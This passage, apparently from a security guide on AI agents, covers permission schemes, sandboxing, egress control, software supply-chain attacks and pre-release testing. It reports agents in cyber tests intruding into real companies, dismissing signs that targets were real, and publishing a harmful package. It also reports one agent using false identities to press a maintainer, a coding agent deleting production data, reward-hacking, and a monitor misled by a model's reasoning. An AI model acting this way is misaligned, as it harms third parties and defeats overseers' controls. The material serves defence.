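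Progent measured wrongful refusals by checking whether agents still completed their legitimate tasks, and found little or no drop in completion. It assumes that the user's own request is safe. In the internal exercise at Anthropic described earlier, the employee pasted in an instruction to send out cloud credentials, so a policy based on that request might well have allowed the agent to send them.

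MiniScope (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) begins with the permissions that services already publish. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets users give one app access to their account on another. One OAuth permission often includes another. For example, permission to manage a calendar includes permission to read it. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope orders permissions by these relationships, assigns them costs, and uses integer programming, an optimisation method, to choose among the sets of permissions that would be sufficient.

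In a simplified example, a task has to read a person's appointments and find when their colleagues are free. Permission to read whole calendars covers both and has a weight of 3, while two narrower permissions cover one each and have a weight of 1 apiece. The program chooses the two narrow ones because they have the lowest total weight, 2. If reading whole calendars had a weight of 2, the options would tie, although they expose different information. Which permissions count as "least" privilege can therefore depend on the weights somebody assigned. *Incomparable Minima* points out that MiniScope's developers don't discuss whether the best answer is unique.

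OAuth permissions have another limit, which Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, set out to remove. A user who wants to send $100 to Bob has to let the agent make transfers, and the bank never learns the amount or the recipient. Finer permissions don't solve this, because some amounts aren't known in advance. Their system, PAuth, sends the user's request to every service involved. If the request is to pay a quarter of the balance at one bank, Citi, from an account at another, Chase, it works as follows:

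1. Chase uses a language model to translate the request into the call it should expect, which is a payment to Citi of the Citi balance divided by four.
2. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in a signed "envelope" that records where the number came from, so the agent cannot alter it.
3. The agent asks Chase to pay $100 and passes on the envelope.
4. Chase checks the signature and the sum. It accepts $100 to Citi, but for $101, or for any other recipient, it asks the user.

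PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks in its developers' tests and blocked all 634 improper calls, some of which had altered amounts or substituted tools. With only 100 legitimate tasks, the true rate of wrongful refusals could still be as high as about 3%. The tests also used unambiguous requests, and the design relies on users to review each request before they submit it. PAuth's biggest drawback is that it is harder to adopt than Progent, which an organisation can install on its own. PAuth requires each service to run a language model, exchange signed envelopes with the other services and receive the user's request.

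Such controls need not make AI systems much slower or more expensive to run. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, present SEAgent, which attaches fixed security labels to agents, tools and databases, tracks how information moves between them, and blocks forbidden routes. No attack in their tests succeeded. In tests with several agents, SEAgent took about as long as the unprotected system and used over 38% fewer tokens, the units of text that determine a model's running cost. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence used for comparison, wrongly flagged up to 20% of legitimate cases in tasks with several tools and reduced task success by up to 34%.

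SEAgent's design assumes that agents exceed their privileges only when an attacker prompts them. Yang and colleagues' results contradict that assumption, and so does the PocketOS deletion, which involved no attacker. The tests of Progent and PAuth also concentrated on manipulated agents and didn't measure how often the same rules would stop an agent that misjudges a task on its own.

### Changing an agent's access during a task

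An agent that summarises issues in the morning and repairs code in the afternoon needs extra permissions only for the repairs. Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", in which the agent starts with a small set of permissions and can temporarily add more within limits set by its owner. Each addition uses part of a budget, and the agent sees how much it would use before it chooses.

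In their GitHub example, a right to read has a weight of 1 and a right to write has a weight of 3. The price rises as the agent approaches a dangerous combination of three things: exposure to untrusted text, access to private data, and a way to send information out or change something. With p of the three present, the price per minute is

total weight × 1 / (1 − p/3).

An agent that has read public issues has already read untrusted text, so p is 1 and borrowing read access to the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding write access to a public repository brings in the second item and raises the rate to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. To save its budget, an agent would therefore use read access to find the fault, request write access when the fix is ready, and give it back afterwards. The software that issues the credentials refuses to grant the third item, however much of its budget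 the agent has left.

The researchers also simulated the attack in which a planted instruction tells the agent to publish private code. The agent gained read access to eight private repositories before its budget ran out, so the budget limited the exposure but did not prevent it. The refusal of the third item blocked publication. It still applied after the agent lost access to the repositories, because the private code remained in the text the model was working from. The same refusal would stop a developer who legitimately wanted to move private code into a public repository, unless the owner made an exception.

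The prices and the simulation are illustrations, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether agents would respond to the prices. The refusals don't depend on agents' response to the prices, but they require every credential the agent can use to come from the software that enforces them. That software would not control a forgotten token in a file, like the one at PocketOS.

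## Isolating the agent from other systems

Isolation limits the damage when someone sets a permission incorrectly. The operator runs the agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep programs inside it from affecting anything outside. In a sandbox that held only the code for its task, the PocketOS agent would not have found the token it used to delete the production data. If the sandbox had also blocked connections to the cloud provider, the agent could not have sent the deletion command even with the token.

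Isolation can't prevent damage to the systems an agent has to work on. The online shop's address-correcting agent must reach the live customer database, so narrow permissions are still the main protection there. Isolation suits tasks that need few connections, such as writing code, running tests or analysing copied data.

A sandbox needs two boundaries, one between the agent and the machine it runs on (the host) and one between the agent and the network. The type of sandbox mostly affects the first. Even a very secure sandbox protects only the host if the agent has an open internet connection.

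### Containers, filtered kernels and virtual machines

Programs rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and use the network. The three common types of sandbox differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the agent can reach.

A container gives a group of programs its own view of the files and the network, but the host's kernel still handles all their requests. The Linux kernel accepts more than 300 kinds of request, and a flaw in how it handles one of them may let a program escape the container. Simple filters reduce this risk by blocking the kinds of request that the task doesn't need. Stronger ones, such as Google's gVisor, handle most requests themselves and pass only a few to the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, so an agent that took over that kernel would still have to break through the software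 that simulates the hardware to reach the host.

| Type of sandbox | What it shares with the host | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The whole kernel | Very little extra memory or starting time |
| Container with a filtered kernel | The parts of the kernel that the filter still uses or allows | Slower work with many files or connections, and some programs fail |
| Virtual machine | The physical hardware and the software that divides it up | Memory for a second operating system, usually a slower start, and more upkeep |

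If an agent deletes the wrong folder, a container limits the damage as well as a virtual machine does. The stronger types of sandbox matter when the agent, or hostile code it has run, exploits a flaw in the kernel. None of the three protects a folder the operator has shared with the sandbox, or an account whose password is stored inside it.

Organisations that test agents' hacking skills have the most reason to use stronger isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to more robust sandboxes and had unreleased models look for ways out of them. Its review of recent tests run with its own sandbox tools found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems it was not supposed to reach. Models had used mistakes in the set-up, but none of these led to a compromise outside. An organisation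 may therefore gain more from checking its settings than from switching to a stronger type of sandbox.

### Controlling outgoing connections

Egress control limits which outside addresses a system may contact. The safest version refuses every connection except those to addresses on a short list. A gateway checks each connection request from the sandbox against the list, then either forwards the request or refuses and records it. The gateway should be outside the sandbox, because an agent with administrator rights inside could otherwise change the list.

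These limits make it harder for an agent to send private data out or attack other people's systems. They also reduce the risk of prompt injection, because the agent reads less outside text. But even a short list can allow a great deal if it includes a site like GitHub, which an agent may need for code but where anyone with an account can also publish. The gateway can allow downloads and refuse uploads, or staff can copy the necessary code into the sandbox beforehand and leave GitHub off the list.

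An agent blocked from the internet may still reach it through an internal service that has its own connection. Suppose a sandbox has no internet access but lets the agent contact a company server that fetches software packages from public sites. The operator has approved both connections. If the agent can make the server contact an address of the agent's choosing, the server becomes a confused deputy and the block on the sandbox has no effect. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recounts that the OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face's systems had got out through an unknown flaw in a service of this kind.

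The company can fill the package server in advance and then disconnect it from the internet. If the server has to stay connected, it needs its own egress limits. The same applies to mail servers, log collectors and any other service the agent can reach.

Shared services can also connect agents that are supposed to be separate. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who compares a package cache shared by separate training runs with the email, Slack and shared documents that personal agents use. Green argues that these shared channels provide the conditions for a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one system to another.

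For cyber tests, Anthropic now asks its partners to block every connection except the one to the model's API, and to keep the API keys outside the sandbox. Anthropic's own computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default, and its internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate.

Such strict limits can make a test less realistic. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for AI developers, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. Irregular published this statement after several of its own tests went wrong.

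### Irregular's tests of Claude, Gemini and Muse Spark

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. The agents were supposed to stay within a simulated network with no internet connection, and Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines were connected to the internet.

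Anthropic discovered this when it reviewed its old tests after the Hugging Face intrusion. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the company reported that it had examined 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. They affected three organisations:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
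- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to go further.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when its reasoning concluded that the target was real.

The agents exploited weaknesses including poor passwords and services that required no login, so they didn't need advanced methods. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

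The first review also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic later found in transcripts that its search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during Irregular's tests in May. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that the tests were meant to stay inside a simulated environment, but Gemini had unintended internet access. Gemini guessed a password in one case and used publicly exposed credentials in the other two. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said that Gemini stopped itself each time and that the company didn't need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked. But the isolation had already failed by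 then, since Gemini had entered protected systems.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was also supposed to stay in a sandbox. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta says a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites a person familiar with the matter who said the agent changed the other company's internal systems. OpenAI disclosed a similar case from Irregular's tests.

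Irregular attributes all these disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario, whose fictional company shared its name with a real website. But Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Both companies say the agents had internet access by mistake.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended" and that the company fixed them within a day. Finding the fault took much longer. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from January, and its review began on 23 July.

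Irregular switched off the affected test, reviewed its logs and said it would document each set-up more clearly with its customers. It also plans to recheck tests before each run, partly because someone may have registered a fictional company's name as a real website since the last run. Google said it had worked with Irregular on the changes to its testing, and Meta said it was investigating.

Anthropic paused its external cyber tests and resumed them with new rules for its partners. It also built a monitor that can block an action and end the run when an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access.

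Trying to open an outside web page from the test machine would have revealed the connection before the first run. Watching what agents did would have been a slower way to discover it, because intrusions were rare. They occurred in six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a team that read every transcript from 1,000 runs would have had about a 96% chance of finding no intrusion. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

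Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, treats the affair mainly as a failure to manage a supplier. This explains how the agents got online, but Anthropic has since concluded that its models' behaviour also contributed. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. It now believes the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and that they acted recklessly.

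Anthropic tested this by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but continued to attack until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model, which had stopped in the original run, usually carried on when Anthropic reran it. An operator therefore can't count on an agent to stop when the sandbox fails, even if it has stopped before. Anthropic believes that none of these incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

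### The UK AI Security Institute's open connection

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge by seven models in July 2026. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. AISI deliberately gave them internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. It had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

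In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but a human maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

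The runs weren't fully separate either. One agent left messages and accounts on GitHub, and later agents found and used them, although each was in its own sandbox. Nine in 43 is therefore a poor guide to how often the model would behave this way elsewhere. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, which may have encouraged it to look for other ways to solve it. But some agents that had everything they needed broke the rules too.

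Willison (2026) called the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and missing filters. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and failed to revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

AISI learned of the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI is now adding detailed network controls to its cyber tests, and staff will have to justify internet access each time. It is also introducing checks that each task can be solved within the rules, and monitoring that can block actions during a run.

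### Why two safeguards can fail together

Anthropic wrote in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A second layer helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails when the first has failed).

Suppose each of two layers fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together once in 10,000 attempts, or 10 times in 100,000. If one cause disables both, the second may fail every time the first does, so they fail together up to once in 100 attempts, or 1,000 times in 100,000.

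Even a small overlap matters. If one in ten of each layer's failures comes from a cause that disables both, they fail together at a rate of about

1/1,000 + (9/1,000)² ≈ 1/925,

or 108 times in 100,000 runs. A third layer with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 100, while removing the shared cause would reduce it to about 8 with just the two layers.

In Irregular's tests, the same misunderstanding made both the network settings and the instructions wrong. The settings should have blocked internet access, and the instructions, which relied on the settings being correct, told Claude that it had no access. This false statement probably made things worse, because it gave the agents a reason to treat real systems as simulated. An instruction not to use the internet would at least have still applied when the connection turned out to be open.

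An automated monitor can make the same mistake as the agent it watches. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the incident transcripts. One type, which reads a model's chain of thought, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A gateway that refuses connections by address doesn't read the agent's reasoning, so that reasoning can't affect which connections it refuses, but the gateway can still fail if its list of addresses contains an error.

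### A checklist before each run

The incidents suggest the following checks. Most apply to any sandboxed agent, but the one about fictional names applies only to simulated tests.

1. Write down every connection the task needs and the reason for it. If a supplier runs the environment, both sides should agree to the same document, because Anthropic and Irregular had different understandings of the set-up.
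2. Block all other outgoing connections, and keep the model's API keys and any unrelated credentials outside the sandbox.
3. From inside the sandbox, try to reach several outside addresses, and stop if any attempt succeeds. Repeat this before every run, since someone may have changed the settings since the last one.
4. List the internal services the agent can reach, and find out whether any of them can contact the internet or carry messages between agents.
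5. Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox while people supervise closely, with orders to stop and report if it gets out. Anthropic recommends doing this without internet access and, ideally, inside a second sandbox.
6. Confirm that the target is running and that the agent can complete the task by the intended route.
7. Check that fictional names and addresses don't match real ones.
8. State which targets and actions are in scope, and phrase the limits as instructions. "Do not access the internet" remains useful if the settings are wrong, but "You have no internet access" becomes false.
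9. Give the live monitor the same statement of scope, then trigger a harmless violation to confirm that it stops the run and alerts someone.
10. Save the configuration, the test results and the name of whoever approved them with the record of the run. If someone finds a fault months later, the organisation can then tell which runs it affected.

SC Media recommends that customers include the last item in their contracts with outside testers. Customers struggled to find out how far the problem at Irregular extended. On 7 August, Martin reported that the company would not say whether the problem had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). Google confirmed the Gemini incidents six weeks later.

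## Checking the models, tools and packages an agent depends on

An agent with narrow permissions and a sound sandbox still runs on components that other people write and update. Its software supply chain consists of the packages, tools, updates and suppliers it depends on. A package is a bundle of code published for others to reuse, and one package often brings in dozens more. Anyone who changes one of them may gain the agent's privileges, as in the procurement scenario.

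Organisations faced attacks through the software they depended on long before they used agents. Attackers got in through the company's build system in the SolarWinds case, through a trusted volunteer in the xz Utils case, and mostly through stolen credentials in a series of self-spreading worms. A defence against one of these routes can be useless against another.

### SolarWinds, xz Utils and the package worms

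SolarWinds makes Orion, a program for monitoring company networks. Attackers broke into the system that turned Orion's source code into the finished program, and in 2020 they used it to add their own code to several updates. SolarWinds signed the updates and released them as usual, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers, including US government departments, installed one of these updates. About nine months passed before anyone reported the attackers' code.

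xz Utils is a free set of compression tools that comes with most versions of Linux. One volunteer had maintained it for years when someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful changes in 2021. Other accounts, probably false ones, pressed the volunteer to share the work, and Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish releases. In February 2024, Jia Tan published a release with a hidden way into computers that accept remote logins. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, reported it 34 days later, after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. By then it had reached test editions of several Linux systems but few machines in production.

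That attack took more than two years of patient work. Agents might do such work with far fewer resources, and one tried something similar in the AI Security Institute's tests.

The worms spread within hours, mainly through npm, the largest public registry of JavaScript packages. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) describes the first, Shai-Hulud, which infected over 500 packages in September 2025. The worm searched a developer's machine for credentials, logged in to npm as that developer, and published infected versions of other packages.

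A second version of the worm in November infected 796 packages with over 20 million combined weekly downloads, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025). It could infect up to 100 packages for each developer it reached. When it could neither spread nor send out stolen credentials, it tried to delete the user's files. Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked over 25,000 malicious GitHub repositories to this version.

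The Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack had been active since 29 April 2026, according to the security company Socket, cited in heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. On 11 May it reached TanStack, a set of free packages for building websites. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions in six minutes without stealing any npm credentials from the project. They had planted harmful files in storage that the release pipeline (the automated system that tests and publishes the code) reused, and their code then used the pipeline's permission to publish. The whole wave of attacks affected more than 170 packages, according to SC Media.

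TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that Miasma emerged after the group behind Mini Shai-Hulud published its code. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the infection of 32 of the software company's packages to a malicious extension for a code editor, which compromised a GitHub account. The attacker also altered configuration files to infect other developers who opened the same folders.

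Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor read configuration files from the project they are working on, and some of these files can start a program. On 3 June, another wave of the Miasma worm added such files directly to GitHub repositories. A developer who opened an infected project in one of these tools could run the worm without installing any package. For Cursor, the worm relied on prompt injection, using a file that contained a written instruction for the agent. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* found at least 123 infected repositories.

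Removing infected components can also disrupt work that relies on them. TechRadar reports that after GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories, other companies' automated jobs that depended on one of them stopped working.

### What an agent adds to the chain

An agent depends on a model as well as ordinary packages. An organisation that runs the model itself downloads the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Unit 42's *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents* warns that attackers upload model files containing hidden programs to trusted sites. The program runs when a developer loads the file, and the model usually still works normally, so the developer notices nothing. Some file formats, such as safetensors, prevent this particular attack by storing only numbers and descriptions.

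If the organisation uses a model over the internet, the provider may change it without notice. The provider can offer a new model under the same name, or alter the instructions and filters around the old one. The organisation may find out only when the agent starts to behave differently.

Tool servers supply an agent with tools, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Many are free projects maintained by strangers, and Unit 42 points out that someone who takes over such a project can make the server harmful after users have adopted it. Users who install every update will then receive the harmful version.

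Unit 42 considers remote servers safer than local ones if the customer trusts the organisation that runs them. GitHub's own server is a good example, because a customer who stores code on GitHub already relies on the company. The choice is harder when the operator is less familiar, because the customer's staff can read a local server's code and keep using the version they read, but can't do either with a remote server.

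According to the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. An attacker could therefore draw agents to a harmful tool by describing it persuasively. The guidance recommends a standard format for descriptions that avoids persuasive language.

*SkillScope* examined the privileges of skills, but the prose in skills and instruction files needs checking as well. A scanner that looks for harmful code may pass a skill that contains none but includes a written instruction for the agent to copy customer records to an outside address.

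A coding agent may also choose packages itself, mid-task, when nobody is watching. The government guidance warns of attackers who publish harmful tools under names similar to legitimate ones. Models also sometimes invent package names. Installing an invented package fails unless someone has registered the name, in which case the agent installs whatever that person published. Because copies of a model share the same weaknesses, many customers' agents may invent the same name. SC Media reports that Claude Mythos 5 published the package during Irregular's tests after set-up instructions named a package that did not exist.

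Agents can also install packages far more often than people do. Outsiders took roughly 20 minutes to notice the TanStack attack. If an organisation's agents set up 600 new working environments a day and installed the latest packages in each, they would set up about eight in that time, on average.

### Six checks and what each would have stopped

The table gives estimates of whether each check would have kept the malicious code out or stopped it from spreading. These are judgements because the outcome would have depended on how carefully an organisation applied the check.

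| Check | SolarWinds | xz Utils | Package worms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of components | No | No | No |
| Signatures and build provenance | No | Signatures no, provenance possibly | Some early copies, but not those from TanStack or Red Hat |
| Pinned versions | Until the next update | Until the next update | Yes, for packages already in use |
| One-week wait | No | No | Yes for most packages, no for infected repositories |
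| Approved list of tools | No | No | Only if it names exact versions |
| Separate rights to publish | No | Only with an independent second approver | Much of the spread |

The government guidance tells organisations buying agents to consult CISA's work on the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. For an agent, the list should also include the model, tool servers, skills and instruction files. Each entry needs to give the component's exact version, its supplier, how it receives updates and which credentials it can reach.

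An inventory shortens the search for compromised software after an attack. It would not have prevented any of these attacks, and Orion would have been listed in it as an approved product. CISA advised organisations to look for Shai-Hulud in their lock files, which record the exact version of every package in a project, including packages installed because other packages depend on them. An agent's working environment may be deleted when its task ends, but any credentials the worm stole there still work, so the organisation needs to save a record of what each run installed.

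**Signatures and build provenance.** To sign a file, the publisher's software computes a digest, a short number that changes if anything in the file changes, and signs the digest with a private key. The customer's software computes the digest again and uses the matching public key to check the signature against it. If the check succeeds, the file is the one the key's holder signed. Build provenance is a signed record of the source code and build system that produced a file.

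The signature on SolarWinds' compromised update was genuine, and a provenance record would have correctly named the company's own build system. Building the same source code again on a separate machine would probably have revealed the attack, because the two programs would have differed.

Jia Tan also signed the xz release legitimately. Provenance might have helped more, because the release included a harmful build instruction that was missing from the project's public source code. A system that built only from the public code would have left it out. Jia Tan could have added the instruction to the public code instead, but other people would have been more likely to see it there.

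Customers who required provenance could have rejected some early Shai-Hulud packages, because the worm published them from developers' machines with stolen credentials. Mini Shai-Hulud got past this check. GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) records that the attackers used TanStack's legitimate publishing identity and left the publishing instructions unchanged, so the packages had valid provenance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* quotes the security company StepSecurity as explaining that provenance confirms which pipeline produced a package, but not that the pipeline was free of an attacker's code. Microsoft (2026) also found authentic provenance signatures on the infected Red Hat packages.

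An attacker can also steal the credentials used to sign software. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that malware reached source code repositories containing the certificates the company used to sign its apps. OpenAI found no malicious software signed with them, but it replaced the certificates and asked all Mac users of its apps to update them by 12 June.

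**Pinned versions.** An organisation pins a component by configuring its software to install one exact release every time, preferably identified by its digest. A version label is less reliable because a supplier may be able to attach the same label to different code. After the attack, TanStack pinned the outside components of its pipeline to digests.

During the first Shai-Hulud outbreak, CISA advised pinning npm packages to safe releases from before 16 September 2025. Pinning works well against worms because the infected versions they publish are new. It would only have delayed the SolarWinds and xz attacks until the next routine update. It also delays security fixes, and it may not cover everything a supplier sends. In the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, customers who had chosen an older version of the program still received the faulty data file.

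A package manager can enforce **a waiting period** by refusing to install any release younger than a set age, such as seven days. The most direct evidence that this helps comes from OpenAI, where the TanStack malware reached two employees' machines and stole a limited number of credentials. OpenAI was already introducing a minimum release age and provenance checks, but those machines didn't yet have the new settings, which the company says would have prevented the download. The minimum age is probably what would have blocked it, since the TanStack packages had valid provenance.

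Waiting one day before installing new releases would have been enough to avoid the malicious TanStack packages. A week is safer, because three days passed between the first malicious change to Red Hat's packages and the public disclosure. But a week's wait would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, and even a 30-day wait would have let in the xz release four days before Freund's report. The setting also would not have stopped Miasma's infected repositories, because developers copied those from GitHub without using the package manager.

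Waiting also relies on somebody else finding the fault first. TanStack acknowledged that the attack on it could have gone unnoticed much longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken the project's tests. An urgent security fix may be worth installing on its first day, so the organisation should name someone who can approve exceptions. The agent shouldn't be able to change the waiting period itself, since it may look for a way around a failed installation.

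Some organisations also block the scripts that packages run during installation, which many of the worms used. This helps but does not replace waiting. Microsoft describes another Miasma attack that ran when a program first loaded the package, so blocking installation scripts did not stop it.

The government guidance recommends limiting agents to approved tools and versions that the organisation regularly verifies. Orion, xz Utils and many of the packages the worms infected would have been on most lists of approved tools, so a list that gave only names would have allowed the compromised versions.

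The list is more useful against the risks that agents add. It prevents an agent from installing a package whose name it invented, or connecting to a tool server that nobody has examined. Files that configure coding assistants need the same control. SafeDep says most code reviews ignore these files and recommends treating unexpected ones as a sign of a supply chain attack. An organisation can have a person approve any change to these configuration files, and open unfamiliar projects only in a sandbox without credentials.

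**The credential that lets someone write code should not also let them release it to users.** The Shai-Hulud worm spread by using publishing credentials it found on developers' machines, and it could not have published infected packages from a machine that had none. Separating the two permissions protects an organisation's users more than the organisation itself, which could still install an infected package from someone else.

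TanStack's pipeline obtained a temporary npm token for each release, so the worm had no long-lived token to steal. But the attackers' code ran inside the pipeline and could obtain a temporary token too. If npm had held each new version until a person approved it from another machine, the attackers probably would not have managed to publish the 84 versions.

In the xz case, Jia Tan had the right to publish releases. Requiring a second maintainer's approval might have helped if that person had compared the release with the public code and was not another of the attacker's identities. Approval would not have helped SolarWinds, because its staff intended to publish the update and did not know what the build system had added.

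Separation means that a coding agent can propose a change but holds no credential that can publish the result. An agent with open internet access might still open its own account at a public registry and publish there, so separation also depends on control of the agent's outbound network traffic.

### What a signature on a model file proves

A signature on a model file shows that the file is the one the key's holder signed. An organisation can use it to confirm that nobody replaced the model between the publisher's computer and its own. But the signature isn't evidence of how the model will behave, because a harmful model can also have a valid signature.

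The same is true of a signed program, as SolarWinds' customers discovered, but a programmer with the source code can look for the harmful part. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and nobody can reliably tell from them what the model will do with every input.

Suppose a supplier trains a model to sort refund requests for an online shop. Someone has slipped a few hundred false examples into the training data that teach the model to approve any request containing a certain phrase. The supplier doesn't know this and signs the model. The shop verifies the signature and tests the model on 1,000 past requests. If the phrase appears by chance in one request in 50,000, the test has about a 98% chance of missing it, but an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every request.

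Scanning the file for hidden programs would not help either, because the file contains none. Unit 42 recommends scanning model files and loading them in isolation until they are found to be clean. These precautions protect the machine from code in the file, but the model's decisions could still harm the shop.

Signing makes test results more useful. If the organisation records the digest of the model it tested, it can check that the weights it is running have not changed. A customer who uses a provider's model over the internet has no file to check. The best substitute is a dated version of the model, if the provider offers one, with a promise not to change it. The government guidance recommends keeping a way to return to an earlier version that behaved well, but this customer can do so only until the provider retires that version. The replacement is a new component, and the customer should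 test it before giving it the old one's privileges.

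## Testing before release, by the developer and by outsiders

An organisation that tests an agent needs to test the model together with the harness, tools, credentials and limits it will run with. The model's developer will have run its own tests, but with a different harness and permissions. A model that behaved well in those tests may behave differently with a customer's tools.

The tests should check whether the agent can do the job, stays within scope when something blocks it, and resists prompt injection. They should also check whether the surrounding limits hold if the agent fails at any of these.

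### Testing the shop's address agent

The online shop's agent corrects addresses when customers write in. The shop can test its competence by running it on a copy of the database with 1,000 old emails whose correct outcome staff already know. The shop should count wrong changes separately from missed ones, because a missed change leaves work for staff while a wrong one sends a parcel to a stranger. The shop will probably have to build this test itself. The Frontier Model Forum says the industry still needs standard ways to measure how reliably agents do sensitive tasks, even when nobody is attacking them.

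Testers should also review how the agent got its results. If the score is the number of emails marked as resolved, an agent can do well by marking them all without resolving any. Earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking abilities.

The PocketOS agent set out to delete a storage volume only after a credential problem interrupted its work. Yang and colleagues also found that simple connection faults made models much more likely to choose broad tools. A test in which every tool works won't reveal this behaviour. The shop should therefore test the agent with a database that rejects some changes and a dummy administrator password in a nearby file. The password opens nothing, but the system records any attempt to use it. The agent passes if it reports the problem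 and leaves the password alone.

The shop can test the limits without waiting for the agent to misbehave. A member of staff logs in with the agent's credential and tries each forbidden action, such as reading bank details or contacting an outside address. Permission rules normally produce the same result for the same request, so one attempt per rule is good evidence, though one attempt wouldn't be good evidence about a model. Surapani and colleagues trace one refused call from a person's instruction, through the check that blocks it, to the audit record. The shop should do the same, because nobody can be alerted to a refusal that isn't recorded.

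Staff will still miss routes that a more skilled attacker would find. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Limits that held against one model therefore need retesting with its successor.

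The test behind that result had its own weaknesses. Nobody was watching the network for intruders, AISI had turned off some of the Windows protections, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against hacking (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), so the results don't describe the products the public can use.

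### How AgentDojo measures prompt injection

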